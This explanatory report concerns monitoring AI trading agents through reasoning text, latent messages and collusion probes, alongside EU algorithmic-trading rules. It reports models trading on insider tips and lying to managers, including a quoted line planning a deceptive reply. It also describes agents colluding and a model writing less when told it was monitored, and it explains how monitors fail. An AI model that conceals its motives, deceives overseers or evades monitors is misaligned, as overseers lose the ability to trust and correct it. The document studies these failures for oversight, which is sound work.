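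## The written reasoning of a trading agent

A language-model agent may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it trades. This text can reveal a motive that would not appear in an order or in a message to another agent. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an insider tip. In some runs GPT-4 traded on the tip and then kept it out of its report to a fictional manager.

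### An insider tip and a cover story

Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the prompt gave GPT-4 a role and put it under pressure to perform, but did not tell it to lie. The researchers also varied the instructions, from emphasising profit to strongly discouraging insider trading. These changes substantially affected how often GPT-4 used the tip.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, which anyone can download. They are newer than GPT-4 but well behind the best models of 2026.

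In their version, the agent receives a public recommendation to hold and a private message revealing an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade and explains its decision to its manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. The researchers used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five situations that varied factors such as the threat to the firm and the risk of detection. The single-agent tests totaled 14,000 runs, with 100 runs of each combination. The researchers also tested teams of three, in which one agent passed on the news, another recommended a trade, and the third decided and reported to the manager.

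| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked directly, if the report hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they traded on the tip more often. Once they used the tip, single agents were almost as likely as teams to hide it. In the highest-pressure situation, which the researchers call existential, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs.

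In one run of Llama 3.1 70B, the manager asked about the merger, and the model wrote in its private reasoning that it had used inside information. It concluded, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response," and then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in market trends. A compliance officer who read only the reply would have seen a plausible explanation and missed the near-confession in the private reasoning.

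Such examples don't show how often an agent's reasoning would reveal its misconduct. Onyame and colleagues had another language model judge the trades, reports and answers, so their percentages measure misconduct, not how visible it was in the private reasoning.

### What a false report does not prove

Shkolnikov argues that a false report is not enough to show that a model intended to deceive. Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade on the tip and deny it, although nothing in the program connects the denial to any advantage. Weighting the coins would make that outcome more common without adding an intention. The high rates of concealment in the repeated experiment therefore don't settle whether the model intended to deceive.

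A better test compares how often a model denies a trade that took place, which protects the profit, with how often it admits to a trade that never took place, which gains nothing. If the model favours only the first lie, the advantage of misleading the manager probably contributes to its choice. A false report is a problem for a regulator whatever its cause, but a firm that wants to prevent another needs to know whether it came from the agent's objective, its instructions or chance in how the model selects words.

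Shkolnikov also gives a reason to distrust explanations that a model writes after the event. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The user repeats this with settings that make every run identical up to that point, then asks for the number, allowing some randomness in the model's answer. Different runs may produce different numbers, which would show that the model had not settled on one when it wrote "DONE".

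An agent may compose its explanation of yesterday's trade only when the manager asks for it. Reasoning written before the trade is better evidence because it could have influenced the decision, but it is still not a transcript of the computation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) calls such reasoning another model output, which an overseer should check by varying the inputs or examining the model's internal workings.

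His example of a trading system with a wrongly learned objective shows how an agent's written reasoning could differ from what drives its trades without the agent lying. A system trained for risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates might in effect learn to hold long-dated bonds. A language-model agent with that habit could write a sensible argument for each purchase and never mention the habit.

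### Legible, faithful and monitorable

An overseer who relies on reasoning text needs to distinguish three properties:

- **Legibility** is whether a person can follow the text.
- **Faithfulness** is whether the text reflects what drove the action.
- **Monitorability** is whether a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can use the text to predict something the overseer cares about, such as misconduct.

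In the invented examples below, an agent buys 2,000 shares because of a tip from a colleague called Sally.

| What the agent writes | Legible? | Faithful? | Could a monitor detect the misuse of the tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally says the merger is tomorrow. Buy 2,000." | Yes | Yes, apart from one obvious step | Yes |
| "The sector has strong momentum. Buy 2,000." | Yes | No | Not from this text |
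| "S mrg T+1, L2k" | No | Yes | Only if it can work out the shorthand |

The first text doesn't state that a merger usually raises the price of the company being bought. A monitor already knows this, so the omission does no harm. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that doesn't write out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The paper is from OpenAI, which measures monitorability for this reason and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring. A complete account of the computation would be more than an overseer needs, and may be impossible to verify.

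### Why an agent might write down its motive

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the leading AI laboratories and elsewhere, gives two reasons why an agent would record something incriminating. The first is necessity. Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only as a token in the text. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the written reasoning.

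The second reason is that models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that wrote they were transferring money because a website had told them to. But this habit is a weaker basis for monitoring, because training can change it.

Buying shares before a merger or widening a spread after a rival does takes very little reasoning, so a capable model could probably do either without writing anything down. A plan to push up a price over many trades and then sell to trend-followers, like the one in Dou and colleagues' later simulations, is more likely to require written reasoning. Reasoning text may therefore be least reliable for detecting some of the simplest forms of market misconduct.

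Even when an agent needs to reason in writing to complete a task, it may not write down its motive. It could work through the size and timing of an order in detail without stating why it wanted the shares. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

### What the 2025 measurements found

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to score reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models' reasoning on difficult tasks scored well. But the scores only measure how models write by default, so they don't show how much models could hide if they tried.

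OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) went further, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. These used three designs, none of them specific to trading:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change one thing, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the agent.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
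- **Outcome property:** the researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

A trading firm could adapt the intervention design to the insider tip by running the agent with and without it. Suppose the agent buys the shares in 24 of 30 runs with the tip and in 6 of 30 without it. The tip then accounts for about 18 of the 24 purchases. If the agent mentions the tip in its reasoning before only three of the 24, the reasoning omits the cause of most of the purchases that the tip produced.

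OpenAI summarises its results with a score called g-mean², which in its basic form is the share of misconduct the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent runs scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI followed two large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline in how easily the reasoning could be monitored, though two runs are little evidence about larger ones. Results varied by subject, and monitors did very badly in one test of whether a model was just trying to please the user.

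Follow-up questions helped too, though the answers themselves added less than what models wrote privately before answering. This is consistent with the Llama run, in which the model's reply to the manager was a denial but its reasoning contained an admission. A firm could ask such questions after a suspicious trade, although Shkolnikov's objection to explanations after the event also applies here.

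OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. Delay might also be a problem for a trading firm, since a quote can be out of date before the smaller model finishes reasoning.

Small samples can make these measurements misleading. In one test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability appeared to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to cases where the intervention's apparent effect was due to chance. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and the rest to measure monitorability. With the new method, too few valid cases remained late in training to tell whether monitorability had declined.

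### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors, which saw only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of text with the reasoning-only monitor and the one that saw everything. It scored higher with the monitor that saw only actions and outputs, but some of that improvement is misleading. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential quarterly figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them in more conspicuous places.

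Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in several tests. It remained in a test using health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A trading agent might similarly adjust a recommendation to suit the head of the desk while writing only about earnings and valuation.

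Astra's wording was also less direct than Sol's in one set of programming tasks. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for clear statements of intent may still miss the workaround.

When told to evade monitoring in other tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. In one evaluation, telling it that a monitor was present could make it write much less. It scored 60.9% on controlling its own reasoning text, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning. Trading on a tip probably requires little reasoning.

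OpenAI says that Astra also broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring if the flags are equally reliable for both models, but a lower count is harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor.

Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's design could encourage other developers to build models whose reasoning is completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its text.

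### Why graders should not score the reasoning

A firm that finds an agent writing about an insider tip might be tempted to train it to stop. Suppose a trade based on the tip earns 1 point in a training simulation. The firm could deduct 2 points either when the reasoning mentions the tip or when the agent makes the trade.

| Agent's behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the tip | Penalty for the trade |
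|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trades and mentions the tip | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Trades without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Penalising a trading agent for mentioning an insider tip makes concealment its most profitable choice. Without that penalty, the agent may still misuse the tip, but it gains nothing by hiding it, so the overseer is more likely to find out. Penalising the trade instead removes the incentive to misuse the tip without penalising what the agent writes. This is practical in a simulation, where the designers planted the tip and know which trades it should rule out. In a real market, the firm would need independent evidence, such as a list of companies about which it holds inside information.

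Korbak and colleagues warn that training can also influence the reasoning indirectly. The same weights often produce both the private reasoning and the final report, so training an agent to write reassuring reports could make its reasoning more reassuring too. They also warn that developers who show reasoning to users may feel legal or commercial pressure to clean it up. A broker that displayed an agent's reasoning to clients would face similar pressure.

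Korbak and colleagues, however, think that supervising the reasoning could teach some models to reason more safely, especially where results are hard to judge. Onyame and colleagues obtained large improvements by training models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. They then trained each model further to match the word choices of an honesty-trained version of the smallest model they had tested from its family. Among teams, the share of runs in which deception continued under questioning fell from 62% to 15%. But they measured actions, reports and answers, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would still reveal the remaining deception.

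Leaving a model's written reasoning ungraded during training may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning, and is fairly confident that no significant pressure acted directly on Astra's. Astra's control over its written reasoning still increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is investigating why, so a bank using such a model cannot assume the next version will be equally easy to monitor.

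### Who gets to read it

Many trading firms rent their models, and a supplier may not provide the models' full reasoning. According to the system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's chain of thought but not GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Access to what agents write offers no protection if nobody reads it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board over about five days. A person who spent one minute on each and worked eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read them.

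Automated monitors are the obvious way to handle that volume. OpenAI now runs them whenever Astra uses tools, including in tests and training, and they can alert staff who can stop the work. A trading firm would also have to decide which orders to hold until the monitor has checked the reasoning behind them, since an agent's order could otherwise reach the market first.

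## Agents that exchange numbers instead of words

A firm can read its agents' reasoning only if they write it down. Several research groups have built teams of language models that pass each other latent messages, which are numbers rather than words, and write nothing until the last agent answers. The published tests cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming, and nobody has documented a trading system that works this way. But the saved computation would appeal to any firm that runs many agents.

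### How one model hands its working to another

A language model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers. The model normally uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and feeds it back in as the next input.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass numbers to each other without first turning them into words. Suppose a trading firm used it to connect three copies of the same model, working as an analyst, a risk checker and a trader.

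1. The analyst processes its instructions and the day's news in the usual way.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its final vector back in as the next input. Vectors from the last layer differ statistically from those the first layer normally receives, so a fixed matrix, calculated once from the model's weights, converts them. The analyst repeats this step, for example 40 times.
3. Every layer stores two sets of numbers for each position in the sequence, called keys and values. Language models already keep this store, the KV cache, so that they don't have to process earlier text again.
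4. The software copies the analyst's whole cache, which covers the instructions and the news as well as the new vectors. It places the copy in front of the risk checker's own cache, layer by layer.
5. The risk checker adds vectors of its own and passes on the enlarged cache. Only the trader writes text.

The risk checker reads the cache using attention, the mechanism that lets language models use information from earlier text. At each step it computes a query, compares the query with every stored key, and averages the stored values, giving more weight to closer matches. In a toy version, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the values 10 and −10. A query of (2, 0) scores 2 against the first key and 0 against the second, which gives weights of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted average is 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 7.6. The calculation is the same whether the risk checker computed the keys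 and values itself or received them from the analyst.

A compliance officer could not read any of the messages between agents that exchange numbers. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a team of agents had to work out how many bees returned to a hive. The team that exchanged text misread the phrase "before that" and answered 15 instead of 75, and a reader can find the misreading in its messages. The team that exchanged numbers answered correctly, but if it had been wrong, a reader could not have told from its messages which agent made the mistake.

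*A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Interlat, a system that transmits last-layer vectors instead of caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects different models through an extra component that converts one model's cache and blends it with the other's. Developers have to train this component, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out. LatentMAS needs no training, but its agents must have layers of the same shape. *SkillMem* (October 2026) uses LatentMAS as its base system.

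Competing firms are unlikely to exchange latent messages, because two banks would need compatible models, or a converter trained on both, and a channel that could carry the data. Qwen3-8B stores 73,728 numbers for each token, so a cache covering 1,000 tokens holds almost 74 million numbers and takes up about 147 megabytes. The same text would take a few kilobytes. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) proposes compressing the cache for this reason. A firm is much more likely to use latent messages among its own agents, or to buy a product that uses them internally.

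### What a firm would gain

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with teams that did the same jobs in text. The table gives some of their results for a chain of four agents, all running Qwen3-8B. Each cell shows the text team's result first and the latent team's second.

| Test | Accuracy | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 92.3%, 93.8% | 2,324, 860 | 1,739, 543 |
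| Harder school science | 94.6%, 94.4% | 2,252, 529 | 2,059, 703 |
| Medical exam | 75.0%, 75.3% | 4,260, 1,555 | 1,923, 928 |
| Programming | 69.5%, 74.6% | 3,695, 1,164 | 3,628, 1,275 |
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 53.3%, 56.7% | 38,596, 8,953 | 2,808, 688 |

Latent teams consistently saved time and tokens. Across all tests, they were about four times as fast as text teams on average. They produced 70.8% fewer output tokens when the agents worked in a chain, and 83.7% fewer when several specialists reported to a summariser. At the medical exam's rates, a firm that gave a latent team 100,000 questions a day would generate about 270 million fewer tokens daily.

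The gain in accuracy is less certain. The mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement there is one more correct answer. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text teams of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the specialists. But the 24 differences they list for each arrangement with Qwen3 models average about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists. A firm would therefore adopt latent messages mainly to save time and money.

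A single model was often faster still. On school arithmetic it took 449 seconds, compared with the latent team's 543, but its accuracy was only 81.1%, so the fourfold speed-up matters only to a firm that has already decided it needs a team.

Agents that reasoned in text but passed their caches to each other scored 90.1% on arithmetic and 71.2% on the medical exam, below both the latent team and the ordinary text team. A firm that wants to keep the reasoning readable might therefore do better if its agents also exchange text rather than caches.

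### How much one vector can hold

Qwen3-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000, so a token carries at most about 17.2 bits (log₂ 152,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about the most that 3,800 tokens could carry.

Zou and colleagues use a lower estimate. They assume that each vector combines 4,096 independent features, each present, absent or reversed. That gives 4,096 × log₂ 3, or about 6,490 bits, equivalent to 377 tokens.

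Even this figure is only an upper limit on what a vector can carry. Slightly different vectors may have exactly the same effect on the receiving model, and most of the possible combinations of features would never arise in practice. At 377 tokens each, 40 vectors could replace about 15,000 tokens of text. Yet on the medical exam, where the text team wrote only 4,260 tokens, the latent team's advantage was 0.3 percentage points. With the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 vectors and then levelled off or fell.

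Another reason to discount the raw figure is that LatentMAS involves no randomness until an agent writes text, whereas a model normally picks each token partly at random. The same model with the same inputs should therefore produce the same cache, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Someone who had the weights and all the inputs could regenerate the message, so in that sense they would learn nothing new from it, though they would still have to work out what it meant.

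### Turning the numbers back into words

The simplest way to read a latent vector is to apply the output step that LatentMAS skipped, a method often called the logit lens. For one of the analyst's vectors, it might return "sell" with a probability of 40%, "reduce" with 30% and "hedge" with 10%. This list of likely next words would give an overseer a hint about the subject, but not whether the analyst was recommending a sale or warning against one.

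Zou and colleagues found some evidence that latent vectors resemble ordinary language. On 300 medical questions, the latent vectors occupied nearly the same region of the model's internal space as the vectors for written answers. This suggests that the two have related content, but it doesn't show what any particular message means.

LatentMAS also has a debug mode, in which each agent writes a text response from the same context while it produces its latent vectors. The vectors go to the next agent and the text goes to the overseer. To test how informative this text was, the researchers checked by hand 100 examples from Qwen3-14B on school arithmetic problems.

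| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debug text correct | 77 | 2 |
| Debug text wrong | 3 | 18 |

The debug text and the final answer were either both right or both wrong in 95 of the 100 cases. This is promising for auditing, but the sample contains far more errors than normal use would. Qwen3-14B answered about 95% of these questions correctly. If the same rates held for 1,000 ordinary questions, the debug text would be faulty for about 43 of the 48 wrong answers and about 36 of the correct ones, so nearly half of the answers flagged for faulty text would be correct.

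The test also measures whether the text predicts the answer, not whether it reports what the vectors contained. In one published example, the planner's debug text includes a step that calculates the cost of a doll. The critic, which was supposed to copy out the plan it received as part of its job, wrote a version without that step and criticised the planner for omitting it. Either the planner's text did not match its latent message or the critic misread the message, and an overseer could not tell which from the text.

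In a team of trading agents, the debug text could leave out a motive, just as ordinary reasoning text can. Writing it would also use some of the time and tokens that the firm adopted latent messages to save, so the firm might turn it on only for a sample of decisions.

An overseer who can't read a latent message can still test whether it has an effect. Denamganaï's replay test would need changes, because a language model cannot reword a block of numbers. But the firm could give the trader the cache from a different day and check whether the trader's order changed.

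### Probes for collusion

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates whether one property is present, without translating the activations into words. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Aaron Rose, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained probes to detect collusion in teams of four agents. Those agents wrote to each other in text, so the results do not show that probes work on agents that exchange numbers. The method could still work on such agents, since agents have activations whether or not they write.

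The researchers trained the probes on invented committee decisions. In the collusive runs, two of the four agents had secret instructions and a private channel before the debate. In one case, the pair had to argue for giving a liver transplant to a patient favoured by the hospital's largest benefactor. The researchers removed runs in which the pair had not actually colluded, leaving 36 collusive runs and 50 honest ones.

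For each agent, the probe calculates a score:

score = z · d

Here z is the agent's activations after its public statements, and d is the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents in the training data. The overseer must then combine four scores into one verdict. The researchers tried five methods, and this invented example compares two of the simplest.

| Agents' scores | Highest score | Average of top two minus average of the rest |
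|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.8, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
| 2.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.15 |

Both teams have the same highest score, but only the first has two agents that stand out. The second method distinguishes the teams better if the overseer has correctly guessed the number of colluders.

The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to situations unlike the committee debates. In one, a form of stock manipulation, two of four analysts had undisclosed holdings in a company called SolarGrid. One praised it while the other raised reasonable-sounding doubts about the alternatives. In another, a blackjack player hid the card count in casual conversation so that a partner could adjust its bets.

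The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. Each range runs from the worst of the five methods to the best.

| Model | Six new types of task, including stock manipulation | Stock manipulation alone | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
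| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | No usable runs | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The blackjack result is the most impressive, because the agents invented a new code for each of the 20 games. Claude Sonnet read the conversations and caught the collusion in only 11 of the games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committee debates. The stock manipulation results rest on at most six collusive runs and six honest ones per model. No method was best everywhere, so an overseer would have to choose one without knowing how well it would work in a new setting.

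The probes did much worse when false alarms had to be rare. With Llama 3.1 70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of collusion across the six new types of task. This comparison included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% rate accurately.

Trading agents interact repeatedly, so an overseer could let evidence build up before acting. Rose and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1. After each interaction, the overseer multiplies it by a number that would average no more than 1 if the agents were honest. If the overseer raises the alarm only when the total reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an honest team is at most 1%. If the number were 3 every time, the total would pass 100 on the fifth interaction, when it reached 243. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this approach at scale.

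A more basic problem is that only the colluders had secret instructions, so a probe might respond to an agent having a secret role instead of to collusion. The researchers checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents, which makes a general flaw in the data less likely. But neither group had secret instructions, so this check can't show whether the probes detected collusion or just secret roles.

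Their test of uninstructed collusion suggests that the concern is justified. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent approved work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73 at identifying these rounds, and three were no better than guessing. The agents put collusive reasoning into words in only two of the 229. The researchers acknowledge that some of the approvals may have been poor judgment rather than collusion. Still, this test came closest to the unrequested coordination that Hall warns about, and the probes performed worst on it.

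Collusion was also harder to detect in larger teams. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC across the new types of task was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B. Telling agents that they were under evaluation slightly lowered most scores. Rose and colleagues also cite later work by Aritra Das and others, in which probes still ranked collusive runs above honest ones when the agents knew about the monitoring. However, the share of collusive runs caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply, and a compliance team needs a fixed threshold to decide when to investigate.

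### Who has access to the numbers

A trading firm that built its own latent team could use all these methods. Its software must already handle the models' internal numbers to pass a cache from one agent to another, so the firm could save those numbers or run a probe on them.

A firm that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it could not use that model to build a team of agents that exchange latent messages. It might still buy a finished product whose agents exchange such messages on the supplier's computers. Only the supplier could then examine the messages, and the firm would have to rely mostly on the supplier's assurances. Outside evaluators could run the same checks before launch if the developer gave them access to the model.

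A trading venue or regulator that sees only orders and trades could not use any of these methods. Even if a regulator got a copy of the cache, the numbers would be of little use without the exact version of the model that produced them. A firm that wanted to explain a trade a year later would therefore have to keep that version after replacing it, along with every input the agents received.

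## Trading rules for algorithms that supervisors cannot read

Regulators already have rules for algorithms that trade too fast for people to follow. The main EU rulebook, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, has applied to investment firms since January 2018. It does not mention AI. Most of its duties concern orders, limits and staff, so a firm can meet many of them without being able to read what its algorithm has learned.

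RTS 6 is still in force. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, explains how to apply it in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted on publishing it. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the chapter on testing and controls in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) was last updated in October 2025.

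The rules apply when a computer decides any detail of an order beyond where to send it, such as its timing, price or size. According to ESMA, they apply even if a person approves every order. Software that only points out an opportunity is exempt if no algorithm then executes the trade. RTS 6 might therefore not apply to a language model that only recommends buying a bond, but it would apply if the model also set the order's price.

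### One agent and two failures

In an invented example, Bank A trains a reinforcement learning agent to make markets in a bond that trades at around 100. Its usual order is for €500,000 of bonds. The agent fails in two ways:

- **Runaway buying.** One morning a faulty data feed stops telling the agent which of its orders have traded. It concludes that it still needs bonds and sends 50 buy orders a second.
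- **Quiet coordination.** Over several months, the agent and a similar one at Bank B settle on a spread of 0.10, when competition would push it to 0.04. A client who buys €500,000 of bonds pays 100.05 instead of 100.02, which costs an extra €150.

| Duty under RTS 6 | Must anyone understand the algorithm? | Runaway buying | Quiet coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The firm must know what behaviour it intends | Caught if the tests include a broken feed | Probably missed |
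| Controlled deployment | No | Loss limited | Missed |
| Pre-trade limits | No | Stopped | Missed |
| Real-time monitoring | Staff must know what to expect from it | Caught | Missed |
| Kill function | No | Stopped, but completed trades stand | No help until somebody notices |
| Manipulation surveillance | Somebody must define a suspicious pattern | Probably caught by the next day | Caught only if the pattern covers it |
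| Annual self-assessment | To some extent | Too late | Possible, if somebody asks about spreads |
| Records | No | Orders can be reconstructed | Quotes can be reconstructed, but not the reasons for them |

### Testing and controlled deployment

Before Bank A uses the agent, it must have a clear method for developing and testing it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. The method must ensure that the agent "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Bank A must test for all three away from the live market. It must also run a conformance test to check that the agent exchanges orders and data correctly with the trading venue.

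A tester can do all this by feeding the agent inputs and watching what it does. If the tests include a broken data feed, they should reveal the runaway buying. Coordination is harder to find because it depends on Bank B's agent, which Bank A does not have. Whether a wide spread counts as unintended is also debatable, since it is profitable and Bank A rewarded the agent for profit.

Bank A must then limit the number of instruments the agent trades, the number of venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. According to the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious. Bank A might begin with one bond, one venue and a maximum position of €5 million, which the runaway agent would reach after ten orders. The limits would not stop the agent from learning to respond to Bank B's quotes, because it can do that with small orders in a single bond.

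### Limits, alerts and the kill function

Every order must pass automatic checks before it reaches the venue, including price collars, caps on its value and size, and a limit on the number of messages the firm sends. A firm must also have an execution throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated person switches it back on.

These checks work well against the runaway agent. Bank A must count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order, so the control still works when the agent has lost track of its trades. At 50 orders a second, the agent would reach its €5 million limit in a fifth of a second.

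Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader that an order is close to a limit. It expects firms to apply value and size limits to a whole order as well as to the smaller orders that an algorithm splits it into. Otherwise, an algorithm stuck in a loop could send thousands of small orders that are each within the limits.

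Pre-trade limits do not affect the coordinated quotes, which are of ordinary size and only 0.05% from the middle of the market, well inside even a tight 1% collar. The limits are meant to contain risk, and a market-maker that quotes too wide a spread takes on less risk.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the agent in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Without the earlier limits, the runaway agent could send 250 orders worth €125 million in that time, so monitoring is a poor substitute for a hard block. Monitoring for disorder would not help against the coordination, because the coordination makes the market look calm and orderly.

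The kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The firm does not need a single button connected to every system, according to guidance from ESMA (2017). Bank A can switch the agent off without working out why it is buying, but the bank keeps any bonds the agent has already bought and must have arrangements for managing them.

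A separate surveillance system must check all of the firm's orders and trades for market manipulation, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. This duty is the most likely to expose the coordination. Bank A could program an alert for when its agent widens its spread straight after Bank B's does. But RTS 6 does not specifically require such an alert, and Bank A's system covers only its own activity and that of its clients. It could show that Bank A's agent follows Bank B's, but not whether Bank B's agent is responding in turn.

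### What the annual review and the records contain

Once a year, the firm's risk managers must review its algorithms, strategies and controls and write a validation report. Internal audit checks the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The firm must also test whether its systems could handle twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months. This tests capacity, so an agent could pass while coordinating with every other agent in the market.

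The preamble to RTS 6 says the review should give a firm "a full understanding" of its algorithms and their risks. That phrase, the most demanding in the regulation, does not appear in the article that sets out the duty. The article requires the firm to consider factors such as an algorithm's code, inputs and dependence on other systems. ESMA says these factors are not standards that firms have to meet.

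The required records cover orders in detail but contain little about the reasoning behind them. A firm that uses high-frequency techniques must record every order, including a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision, and keep the records for five years. All firms must record each material change to their trading software, including its date, its nature, and who made and approved it. But RTS 6 does not expressly require firms to keep a neural network's old weights or a language model's prompts. An investigator could rebuild Bank A's quotes to the microsecond four years later but might have no copy of the agent to test.

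### How much a firm has to understand

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. When the European Commission adopted the rules in 2016, it could reasonably assume that somebody at the firm or its supplier would be able to explain an algorithm's decisions. Bank A's engineers can describe their agent's reward, inputs and training, but may be unable to say why it settled on 0.10.

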